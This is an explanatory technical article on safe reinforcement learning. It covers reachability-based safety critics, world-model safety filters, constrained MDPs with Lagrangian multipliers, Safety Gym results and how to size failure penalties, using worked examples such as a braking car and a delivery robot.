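Computing the tube exactly means storing a value for every cell of a grid. One test problem in *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) is a model of an F-16 with 16 variables. At 100 values per variable, the grid would need $10^{32}$ cells.

Researchers get round this with a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates the danger of an action from examples. Some critics estimate the probability of failure, and others estimate $V$. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) credits work from 2019 with extending Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to many dimensions in the second way. The network trains on a discounted version of the recursion:

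$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\left\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}.$$

Discounting ensures that repeated updates converge to a single answer. It also shrinks the tube, because it mixes in the current value of $h$, which is positive until the moment of failure. For the car at $(5, 4)$, the exact value is −1. The value rises to −0.05 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and to +0.81 with $\gamma = 0.8$, which classifies the state as safe even though a crash is unavoidable. The error vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

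The larger loss is the guarantee that states classified as safe are safe. Li and colleagues prove that if the critic's error never exceeds some bound, requiring a margin of that size keeps unsafe states from being classified as safe. But they have no way to establish the bound, left the margin at zero in their experiments, and describe learning an accurate critic during training as an open challenge. Instead, they measured the *false-safe rate*, the share of states classified as safe from which the agent then fails. On the F-16 and on a quadrotor with nine variables, their method had the lowest rate of the methods compared. On a simpler quadrotor task, it classified the fewest states as safe, and a competing method that classified more states as safe was also more often right.

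A braking car is a good test of a critic because the true stopping distance is known. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), Hao, Liu and Xu trained a critic on a car with the same two variables, distance and speed, and compared the critic's boundary with the true stopping distance. The two agreed over most of the state space, with larger errors in states the agent had rarely visited. After 1,600 updates, the policy stopped in time from all 15 test states, at a cost on average 1.05% above the optimum. Three of the four competing methods failed to stop in time from at least one state.

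Hao and colleagues train their critic on the current policy, so it estimates which states this policy will keep safe. Like many critics, it also discounts future failures. In the simplest case, where each state is either a violation or not, a failure that is certain to happen in $N$ steps gets the value $\gamma^N$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a certain crash 45 steps away gets about the same value as a 10% chance of crashing immediately.

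The later behaviour assumed in training the critic matters just as much. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) trains an adversary to cause as many violations as possible, then uses the adversary's critic to decide when a safety policy should take over. This measures how soon harm could happen, not whether the agent can still prevent it. Braking at $(5, 4)$ cannot prevent a crash, while braking at $(1, 1)$ stops the car in time. After either action, an adversary that took control could hit the wall on the next step, so a critic that counts only collisions gives both the same score. The paper's proof that the safety policy reduces violations assumes that every state has a reachable safe neighbour, which isn't true of the car at $(5, 4)$.

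### Reachability inside a world model

For a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, nobody has a list of state variables or an equation for how the sweets move. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore compute the tube inside a *world model*. This combines an encoder for the camera images, whose output is called the *latent state*, with a network that predicts how an action will change that state. The method has four steps:

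1. Record the robot acting, including some failures, and train the world model on the recordings.
2. Label images as safe or failed, and train a classifier on the latent states. Its output serves as $h$.
3. Learn $V$ and a safety policy by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so that the robot doesn't have to fail again.
4. While the robot works, predict the latent state that each proposed action leads to. If its $V$ is above a small positive threshold, let the action through, and otherwise let the safety policy act.

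The first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a round obstacle. This problem has only three variables, so a grid gives the exact answer. The safety policy, using camera images and the car's heading, avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states that were truly safe. A policy trained on the true state avoided it from 246.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28, when the blocks lay flat, whereas $V$ marked the state as unsafe from step 14, when they began to tip. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy also compared their filter with SQRL, which uses a critic to estimate the probability of failure. Both filters used the same world model and failure classifier,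 and each was tested from 50 starting positions.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's threshold prevented few additional accidents but stopped most of the work. The table has only one threshold for the reachability filter, so it doesn't show whether that filter is less sensitive to its threshold. One run in five still ended in failure.

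The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 runs of random movements and 300 demonstrations, half of which spilled sweets. A policy that had learned to grasp the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter it spilled in four, and three of those lost a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and move differently.

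These results extend a computed definition of danger to harms that nobody can write as an inequality. But the world model can predict only the kinds of outcome in its training data, which therefore had to include 150 spills of the sweets. Spilling sweets does little harm, but for failures that must never happen, the examples would have to come from a simulator or from accidents elsewhere. A new kind of failure also normally requires learning $V$ again. *AnySafe* avoids this by training one critic on many possible failure sets, each defined by an image from the recordings.

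### Tubes that are too small or too large

If the estimated tube is too small, the filter intervenes too late to prevent failure. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, reproduced this with a simulated arm that has to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Small errors in the world model made $V$ too optimistic, and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy's filter took over only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. In another test, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The filter's estimates hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle.

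A filter called UNISafe checks the model's own confidence by running several predictors and treating strong disagreement between them as danger. This didn't help in the slippery zone, where the predictors all made the same wrong prediction. On the arm, they disagreed so often that the safety policy kept taking over and the robot stalled. The same design produced a tube that was too small in the first task and too large in the second.

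Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras then show. Recent errors set a radius $r$, and the filter uses the worst value within that distance of the predicted latent state $\hat{z}$:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}) = \min_{\|z - \hat{z}\| \le r} V(z).$$

Cao and Bansal tested this correction on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan, replaying throws that had originally missed. When the camera images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the best competing filter prevented half as many misses as theirs. The correction reacts only once predictions have started to go wrong, and it has no formal safety guarantee. It also left more tasks unfinished in simulation when the world model was wrong. Cao and Bansal accept the unfinished tasks because a robot that has stopped can carry on later, while a toppled vase is irreversible.

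When the tube is too large, the agent stops working, as it did in Mootz and colleagues' maze when the encoder had discarded the block. Even when they gave a filter the true state, the ball stopped short of a reachable goal, without any collision, in 22% of episodes. The fewer unsafe actions they allowed this filter to accept, the more safe ones it rejected. It rejected 5% of safe actions when allowed to accept 20% of unsafe ones, 26% when allowed 2%, and 60% when allowed 0.2%.

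The agent may also keep moving without making progress. Rahman and colleagues describe a deadlock in which the safety policy repeatedly rescues the agent and the task policy takes it straight back to the same dangerous state. They add that for an expensive robot this can be an acceptable way to wait for a human operator.

Engineers can test whether a tube is too small by starting the agent in states that the critic classifies as safe, running the safety policy and counting the failures. Showing that a tube is too large is harder, because when the safety policy fails from a state marked unsafe, a better policy might still have succeeded. Engineers can count both errors only where an exact solution exists, as for Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy's steering car. There the image-based critic wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. When the researchers retrained the world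 model on data without any right turns, the critic also marked states as unsafe if the car could escape from them only by turning right.

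## Limiting danger with a constraint

A safety filter blocks dangerous actions one at a time. Designers can instead rule out whole policies during training by limiting how much harm a policy may do on average. The usual model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $d$ to an ordinary MDP, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

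$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost. Both are usually discounted. Each kind of harm can have its own cost function and limit.

### Two routes and one limit

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes on every trip. The safe route gives a reward of 5 and never leads to a crash. The risky route gives an average reward of 10 but leads to a crash with probability 0.1. A crash has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, so the expected cost of a trip equals the probability of a crash. The designers limit the expected cost per trip to 0.04.

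If the robot takes the risky route with probability $p$, it earns $5 + 5p$ and crashes with probability $0.1p$. The limit caps $p$ at 0.4, so the best policy takes the risky route on 40% of trips and earns 7. Always taking the safe route earns only 5, and always taking the risky one exceeds the limit.

In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, at least one of the best policies makes no random choices. Adding a limit removes that guarantee. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Altman with showing that a finite CMDP has a best policy that stays the same over time but may have to choose at random. They connect the randomness with problems that have several limits, but one limit is enough in the robot's case.

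If the problem is small and the dynamics are known, a computer can find the best policy exactly. Let $x(s,a)$ be how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d,$$

together with equations that keep the frequencies consistent with the dynamics. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently at moderate sizes. The robot's version has two unknowns that add up to 1. An agent that is still learning the dynamics can't use this method, because it doesn't have the equations.

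### A fine that adjusts itself

Such an agent usually relies on a *Lagrangian method*, which replaces the limit with a fine $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes these methods as dominant among those that learn without a model of the dynamics. The fine, called the *multiplier*, changes during training:

1. Start with a small multiplier, such as zero.
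2. Train the policy for a while on the reward minus the fine, $r - \lambda c$.
3. Estimate the policy's expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ from recent episodes.
4. Raise the multiplier if the cost is over the limit and lower it if the cost is under: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\}$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
5. Go back to step 2.

After the fine, the risky route is worth $10 - 0.1\lambda$ to the robot and the safe route is still worth 5, so the two are equal at $\lambda = 50$. With a fixed fine of 49, the risky route is worth 5.1 and the robot always takes it, while at 51 it is worth 4.9 and the robot never does. At exactly 50, every mixture of the two routes is equally good and nothing makes the robot settle on 40%, so no fixed fine reliably produces the best policy.

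The multiplier of 50 is also the extra reward the robot could earn per unit of additional risk allowed. Relaxing the limit from 0.04 to 0.05 would let the robot take the risky route half the time and earn 7.5 instead of 7. Dividing the gain of 0.5 by the extra risk of 0.01 gives 50.

Suppose the multiplier starts at 1, the step size is 100, and the robot switches to whichever route is currently better after every update. At first it always takes the risky route. Its crash rate of 0.1 is 0.06 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 6 each round and reaches 55 after nine rounds. The robot then switches to the safe route, and the multiplier falls by 4 each round it stays there. From then on the multiplier cycles through 55, 51, 47, 53 and 49. The robot takes the risky route in two of every five rounds, so over a full cycle it crashes on 4% of trips and earns 7 on average, as it should. But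 if a designer stopped training when the multiplier was 47, the robot would crash on one trip in ten. The robot also broke the limit in each of the first nine rounds.

Neural network policies change more gradually, but they also swing between breaking the limit and being too cautious. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the multiplier lags behind the policy's behaviour, so the fine stays too low for a while and then overshoots. One remedy is to update the multiplier with a PID controller, a tool from engineering that responds to the current violation and how fast it is changing, as well as to accumulated past violations. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* says this solves the problem, but Zhang and colleagues say it adds settings to tune and often does no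 better than the ordinary update. In their own experiments, it reduced the swings but often lowered reward.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing a Lagrangian method with a hard safety filter, because the policy may break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting. It says physical systems often still need separate safeguards.

### What an average hides

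Suppose again that a car's cost is its speed on contact with the wall. One car scrapes the wall at 0.5 metres per second on every approach. Another usually stops in time but hits the wall at 15 metres per second on one approach in 30. Both have an expected cost of 0.5, so a CMDP treats them as equally safe. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) makes this objection to expected cost in general.

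Other kinds of constraint can distinguish between the two cars. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that failure ever happens during an episode. Another kind limits *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. A third kind sets a limit that must hold with certainty at every step.

| Constraint | Scrapes every time | Crashes once in 30 |
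|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.5 | Met (0.5) | Met (0.5) |
| Chance of any contact at most 5% | Broken (100%) | Met (3.3%) |
| Average cost of the worst tenth at most 1 | Met (0.5) | Broken (5) |
| Cost at most 1 at every step, with certainty | Met | Broken |

The car that crashes does better under the chance constraint, because the constraint counts contacts regardless of their speed. So a constraint that sounds stricter isn't necessarily better, and the choice depends on which harm matters.

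Trained agents can have costs as uneven as the second car's. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) includes 1,200 test episodes of a simulated car trained with a Lagrangian method. The car stayed within the limit in about 79% of them, but in 13.2% its cost was more than four times the limit. So when the car exceeded the limit, it usually exceeded it by a wide margin. The mean cost, 36.1, doesn't show this split.

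Eckel and colleagues propose measuring how long violations last. They compare two paths around a forbidden zone with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. They argue that the longer violation does more harm and that the agent learns less from it about where the boundary is. The claim about harm is plausible for overheating or worn joints, but a crash can happen in a single step.

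Wachi and colleagues work out how seven kinds of constraint are related. The probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$P(\text{some } s_t \in \mathcal{F}) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of steps with } s_t \in \mathcal{F}\right].$$

An ordinary expected-cost limit can therefore enforce a chance constraint, though it may be much stricter than necessary. If a car that hits the wall stays in contact for 20 steps, a limit of 0.04 on expected unsafe steps allows crashes on at most 0.2% of approaches.

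In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) accepted this extra strictness when they trained a humanoid robot and a drone. Their theory covers chance constraints directly, but scoring each episode only as safe or unsafe tended to stall learning, possibly because the feedback was sparse. They instead assigned a cost to each unsafe step.

Wachi and colleagues also show that a limit on total cost can be rewritten as a limit on each step. For example, the electric car must not use more energy than its battery holds. If $\eta_t$ is the energy left at step $t$, the car stays within its total exactly when every step uses at most $\eta_t$. Their most general certainty-based constraint is therefore a per-step limit that may change over time. They add that requiring constraints to hold with certainty usually makes the agent safer but reduces its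 reward.

A policy can satisfy the constraint of never entering the failure set only by staying out of the backward reachable tube. Li and colleagues prefer this constraint to a limit on expected cost because a policy can meet such a limit while individual runs still fail, and because the best value of $d$ varies between tasks. On two simulated speed-limit tasks, their method had the lowest cost of those compared, with competitive reward.

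A single multiplier suits such constraints poorly because it applies the same penalty everywhere. According to Zhang and colleagues, this makes the agent too cautious in safe places while leaving it unsafe in dangerous ones. They train a network that sets a separate multiplier for each state. When the simulated robot moved faster, the multipliers rose around each obstacle, which is appropriate if braking distances are longer. An earlier multiplier network gave nearly uniform high values at high speed, so its multipliers no longer separated dangerous places from safe ones.

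### The case for keeping safety apart from reward

Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning should become the standard formulation of safe exploration. One of their arguments is that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. The delivery robot's requirement of at most 4% crashes is easy to state, but finding the critical fine of 50 required knowing both routes' pay and crash rates. If the risky route's pay rose to 15, the critical fine would be 100, and a robot with a fixed fine of 51 would go from never crashing to crashing on one trip in ten, while the 4% limit would still express the same requirement. OpenAI summarises the idea as picking outcomes and letting algorithms find the trade-offs.

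Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing cost further brings no meaningful benefit. A fixed fine still applies to every crash after that point is reached. With a fine of 51, the robot gives up 2 in pay to avoid crashes that its designers were willing to accept.

Finally, they argue that a fixed penalty doesn't require the agent to be safe during training, even if the final policy is safe. Constraints do require this, but Lagrangian methods often fail to meet the requirement, as in the robot's first nine rounds. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them if they neither store past experience nor learn a model.

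Recent robot experiments support the argument about choosing penalties. When Mestres and colleagues trained the humanoid to squat, a fixed penalty did about as well as their constrained method if they chose its size well. But the right size depended heavily on the task, and they knew of no way to choose it in advance. For the drone, larger penalties made training unstable.

*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, but acknowledges the case for penalties. Fixed penalties fit into existing training software, often work adequately, and suit preferences that have no natural threshold. Constrained problems are harder to solve, and training may oscillate or diverge. The paper still argues that convenience is not a good enough reason to turn a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off.

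A deeper objection is that someone still has to write the cost function, and a designer who would have forgotten to penalise a harm in the reward can just as easily leave it out of the cost. Ray and colleagues address the objection that constraints only move the alignment problem around, replying that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn cost functions too. They also conjecture that dividing behaviour into dos and don'ts makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks.

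This reply doesn't remove the objection, because other methods still have to define the cost function. If the delivery robot's cost counts only crashes, the robot can drive through flower beds on every trip and still meet any limit. A separate cost has a narrower advantage, which is that people can inspect and measure it without knowing the task's reward, and can change the reward without unintentionally changing how much harm they have agreed to accept.

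### Safety Gym and the 2019 results

To compare algorithms, Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, where a simulated robot does a task in a cluttered space. The robot is either Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. It has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons, or push a box to a target. Depending on the environment, it must avoid marked danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe path.

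Each combination of robot and task has a version without hazards, one with some, and one with many. That makes 18 environments with constraints and nine without. Every unsafe step adds 1 to the cost. An episode has 1,000 steps, and the experiments limited the expected cost to 25, so a robot could be unsafe for an average of 2.5% of its steps and still meet the limit.

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures:

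- the average reward per episode
- the average cost per episode, which should be within the limit
- the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps

The cost rate counts harm that the final policy no longer causes. One weakness, which Ray and colleagues acknowledge, is that a run that swings between very safe and very dangerous behaviour can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

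They tested two standard algorithms that ignore costs, PPO and TRPO, and Lagrangian versions of both. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which solves a small constrained problem at every update. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives, CPO chooses the change $\Delta\theta$ in the policy's parameters that solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c + b^\top \Delta\theta \le d, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta \le \delta.$$

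The vectors $g$ and $b$ are estimates of how reward and cost respond to small changes to the policy. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, where those estimates should be reasonably accurate.

The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1 on each measure. "Excess cost" is how much the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
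|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods but broke the limit in almost every environment. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, so by their rule the Lagrangian methods won. They attribute CPO's failure to errors in its approximations. The result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Joshua Achiam, the first author of that paper, was also an author of the 2019 study. Ray and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, tuned the algorithms by hand, and left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 paper had used.

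On Doggo, PPO learned to walk. The Lagrangian methods were safer but earned almost no reward, with PPO-Lagrangian scoring 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05. CPO moved about, but its excess cost was slightly higher than that of PPO, which ignored costs. None of the algorithms learned to walk safely.

### Where results stand in 2026

Later researchers mostly use Safety-Gymnasium, an extended version with more robots and tasks. With the method in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, published in November 2026, Doggo broke the limit in fewer than 0.5% of episodes when it had to reach goals, and its reward was close to the best of the methods compared. The environments and measures differ from those of 2019, but safe walking is now possible. With a simulated racing car, the same method kept violations low by giving up reward.

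Researchers disagree about how well the older methods work. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) found that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian generally met the limit of 25, though their costs varied more around it than those of the paper's own method. In *SteinGate* (2026), the Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit for long periods, and CPO's cost was close to or above it. Both papers propose a new method and use the older ones as a comparison, so the researchers had little reason to tune the older ones as carefully.

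*CRAX* (2026), a new benchmark, ranks two other algorithms highest. P3O penalises only the part of the cost that exceeds the limit, and FOCOPS finds the best nearby policy within the limit before fitting the network to it. Subtracting the cost from the reward led to a compromise with no guarantee of meeting the limit. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, P3O struggled to meet the constraint even on simple tasks. Those experiments ran for only four million training steps and used a different kind of limit, so a ranking from one set-up may not hold in another.

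Mestres and colleagues train with a constraint but no multiplier. At each update, their method considers only directions that should keep the cost within the limit, and picks the one closest to the direction that improves reward fastest. In simulated squatting, it had fewer violations than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, while earning more reward than CPO and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. The trained policies then worked on real robots, a Unitree humanoid and a small drone, without further training. A theorem bounds the violations during training, but the experiments used fewer trial runs and different step sizes than it requires.

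Better multiplier updates also help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, adapted a control technique that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It cut the number of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. Those are the best cases, but they suggest that much of the trouble with Lagrangian methods comes from how the penalty changes rather than from using a penalty.

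### Reading the training curves

Plots of reward, cost and the multiplier during training can reveal a badly chosen limit. If no policy can meet the limit, the cost levels off above it while the multiplier keeps rising. Suppose the delivery robot's safe route also led to a crash on 5% of trips. The cost would then be at least 0.01 over the limit, and with a step size of 100 the multiplier would rise by at least 1 every round. The reward would soon have almost no influence on the policy.

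If the limit $d$ is too loose, the cost stays below it, the multiplier stays at zero, and the agent behaves as it would without a constraint. Training a second agent that ignores costs is a good way to check for this. Ray and colleagues included PPO and TRPO, which ignore costs, partly to confirm that their environments weren't safe by default.

A limit that is too tight can produce low cost and almost no reward, as with PPO-Lagrangian on Doggo. The same result can come from an algorithm that fails to find a good policy within a reasonable limit. Relaxing the limit doesn't always show which explanation is right, but if any policy, even a hand-written one, can do the task within the original limit, the limit wasn't too tight. If cost swings above and below the limit and reward rises and falls with it, the multiplier's update is more likely the cause.

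An incomplete cost function is much harder to spot because the cost and reward curves can show no sign of the problem. Safety Gym's easier goal-reaching environments include one vase that the robot can hit at no cost. A robot could knock it over in every episode while its cost stayed below 25 and its reward kept rising. Someone would have to count collisions with the vase separately to notice.

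## Limiting danger with a penalty, and how large it must be

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward when the agent enters an unsafe state. It is hard to work out in advance what amount will meet a requirement such as the delivery robot's limit of 4% crashes. But if the agent must never fail, in theory any penalty above a certain size works, and a short calculation gives a size that is large enough.

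### A bound from the time to failure

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) ask the engineer to specify only the failure set. They change the learning problem so that an agent that enters this set stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. Rewards elsewhere are unchanged and lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.

An unsafe action is one that takes the agent into the backward reachable tube. Suppose failure always follows within $H$ steps of such an action. At best, the agent earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then pays $C$ forever, so the return is at most

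$$\frac{(1-\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^H C}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever. Even if it earns only $r_{\min}$ at every step, its return is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The agent prefers every safe action to every unsafe one if the first return is lower than the second, which means

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

The table shows the results for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The last column converts $C$ into an equivalent one-time penalty, $C/(1-\gamma)$, which the agent receives when it fails.

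| Steps to failure, $H$ | Most reward before failure | Weight of a penalty $H$ steps away | $C$ must exceed | One-off penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.904 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.366 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 99 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,100 |

The longer failure is delayed, the larger the penalty must be, for two reasons. The agent has more time to collect reward before it fails, and discounting reduces the weight of the eventual penalty. The second effect soon dominates, because the total reward before failure can never exceed 100 here, while the penalty's weight keeps shrinking by 1% per step.

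For the coarse car with a top speed of five cells per step, the tube stopped growing after four rounds of calculation. A crash therefore follows at most five steps after an unsafe action, and a one-off penalty of 5.2 is enough. An engineer who hasn't computed the tube can instead use any upper limit on the time to failure. Thomas and colleagues point out that a driver never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop.

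The required penalty also depends on where the reward scale starts. If the agent loses up to one point per step instead of gaining up to one, the one-off penalty for $H = 10$ rises from 10.6 to 110.6. An agent that survives might lose 100 points in total, so without the larger penalty, it could lose fewer points by failing.

The bound assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, the rewards are bounded, and one value of $H$ covers every state in the tube. It applies only to the best policy for the changed problem, so the agent may still fail many times while learning.

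### When the outcome is uncertain

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to uncertain dynamics. They class an action as dangerous if even the best policy afterwards would fail with probability at least $p$, and they assume that failure then follows within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One of the conditions they derive is

$$C > \frac{(1-q\gamma^H)\,r_{\max} - (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H - p},$$

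which works only if $q\gamma^H > p$. But they also note that $q$ cannot be larger than $p$, and in that case no penalty satisfies the condition. Their note is right if some action has a risk of exactly $p$. The condition can still hold if there is a gap between the risks of safe and dangerous actions.

Suppose every safe action carries a risk below 1%, while every dangerous one leads to failure within ten steps at least half the time. With the same rewards and discount factor as before, the one-off penalty must exceed about 124, roughly twelve times the penalty needed when outcomes are deterministic. On a road that gets gradually icier, no such gap in risk separates safe actions from dangerous ones, so the derivation doesn't provide a penalty size.

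### Testing the bound

Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm called SMBPO. It learns several models of the dynamics and uses them to predict ten steps ahead from states the agent has already visited, so the agent can learn from predicted failures as well as real ones. It also recalculates $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards so far.

They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that had to move forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth, a two-legged "cheetah", had to avoid hitting its head on the ground. SMBPO earned about as much reward as methods that don't learn a model, or more, and had far fewer failures. The same algorithm without the penalty learned about as quickly but failed more often. When they set $C$ by hand, a larger value led to fewer failures but slower learning.

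These experiments support using the penalty, but they don't test the guarantee. For learned models, the theory requires the agent to plan for the worst prediction any model makes. Thomas and colleagues used the average prediction instead, because planning for the worst seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore. They also had the agent look ten steps ahead because that worked slightly better than five, without measuring how long failure could take. Looking further ahead would cover slower failures, but prediction errors build up with every step.

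*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the argument to agents that learn only from recorded data. It uses the time to failure to cap the estimated return of unsafe actions.

### A finite penalty is enough, under conditions

Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic dynamics. If rewards are bounded and there is a limit on how long failure can take once it has become unavoidable, then there is a finite penalty $p^*$ above which an optimal agent that starts in the safe set stays there and earns as much reward as any policy that never fails. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the best policy, because an agent that never fails never incurs the penalty. They call the resulting estimates of return a *safe value function*.

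In continuous time, their formula for a sufficient one-off penalty is

$$p^* = (R\tau - V_{\min})\,e^{T/\tau} - R\tau.$$

Here $R$ is the highest reward available in the tube, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return from any safe state under the best policy that never fails, $T$ is the longest time failure can take, and $\tau$ measures how far ahead the agent looks.

In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses one point per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the edge, it gains one point per second while falling, and then it breaks. Suppose $\tau$ is one second and the robot needs five seconds to cross the shelf. The penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one second, and 295 if it lasts five. But if the robot receives the penalty as it crosses the edge, 2 is enough even for the longer fall. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise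 penalising the earlier of two linked events when both make failure certain. This requires knowing at least part of the tube.

The second example is a simplified satellite with a small thruster, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The reward is 1 whenever the satellite is close to the right height, whatever its speed, and $\gamma$ is 0.6. With a penalty of 1, some states from which the satellite was certain to fail had higher values than safe ones. The penalty had to reach 111 to prevent this, partly because the horizon is short. At $\gamma = 0.6$, a penalty of 111 nine steps away counts for only about 1.1.

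The size of the penalty needed also depends on the reward function. A satellite that is about to crash can still collect reward as it passes through the right height. When the researchers instead rewarded only reaching that height and staying there, any penalty above zero was enough. When they subtracted points for speed and thruster use, the penalty had to be at least 136.

The theorem does not cover neural networks. A network's estimates for safe and doomed states influence each other, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough.

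### Learning the penalty during training

Designers often don't know the time to failure or the range of returns, so in *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) have the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. They also allow for chance, calling a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as the environment permits. The *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe in this sense, whatever the rewards for the task.

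In the simplest example, an unsafe end state is one step away, the goal is two steps away, and the agent loses one point per step. The agent does best by entering the unsafe state, because it then loses one point instead of two. Going to the goal becomes better once the agent loses more than two points for entering the unsafe state.

Their general formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

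$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\right\}.$$

The *diameter*, $D$, is the longest expected time to reach an end state under any policy that is certain to reach one. The *controllability*, $K$, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. If a better policy lowers the risk by one percentage point, the penalty must be 100 times as large as if it lowered the risk from 100% to zero. For the delivery robot, the formula gives −50, the same size as the critical fine.

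Taken literally, the definition makes $K$ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so it must exclude such pairs. The 2023 paper presents the formula as exact, but Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in a poster also titled *ROSARL*, give only upper and lower bounds and state that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard.

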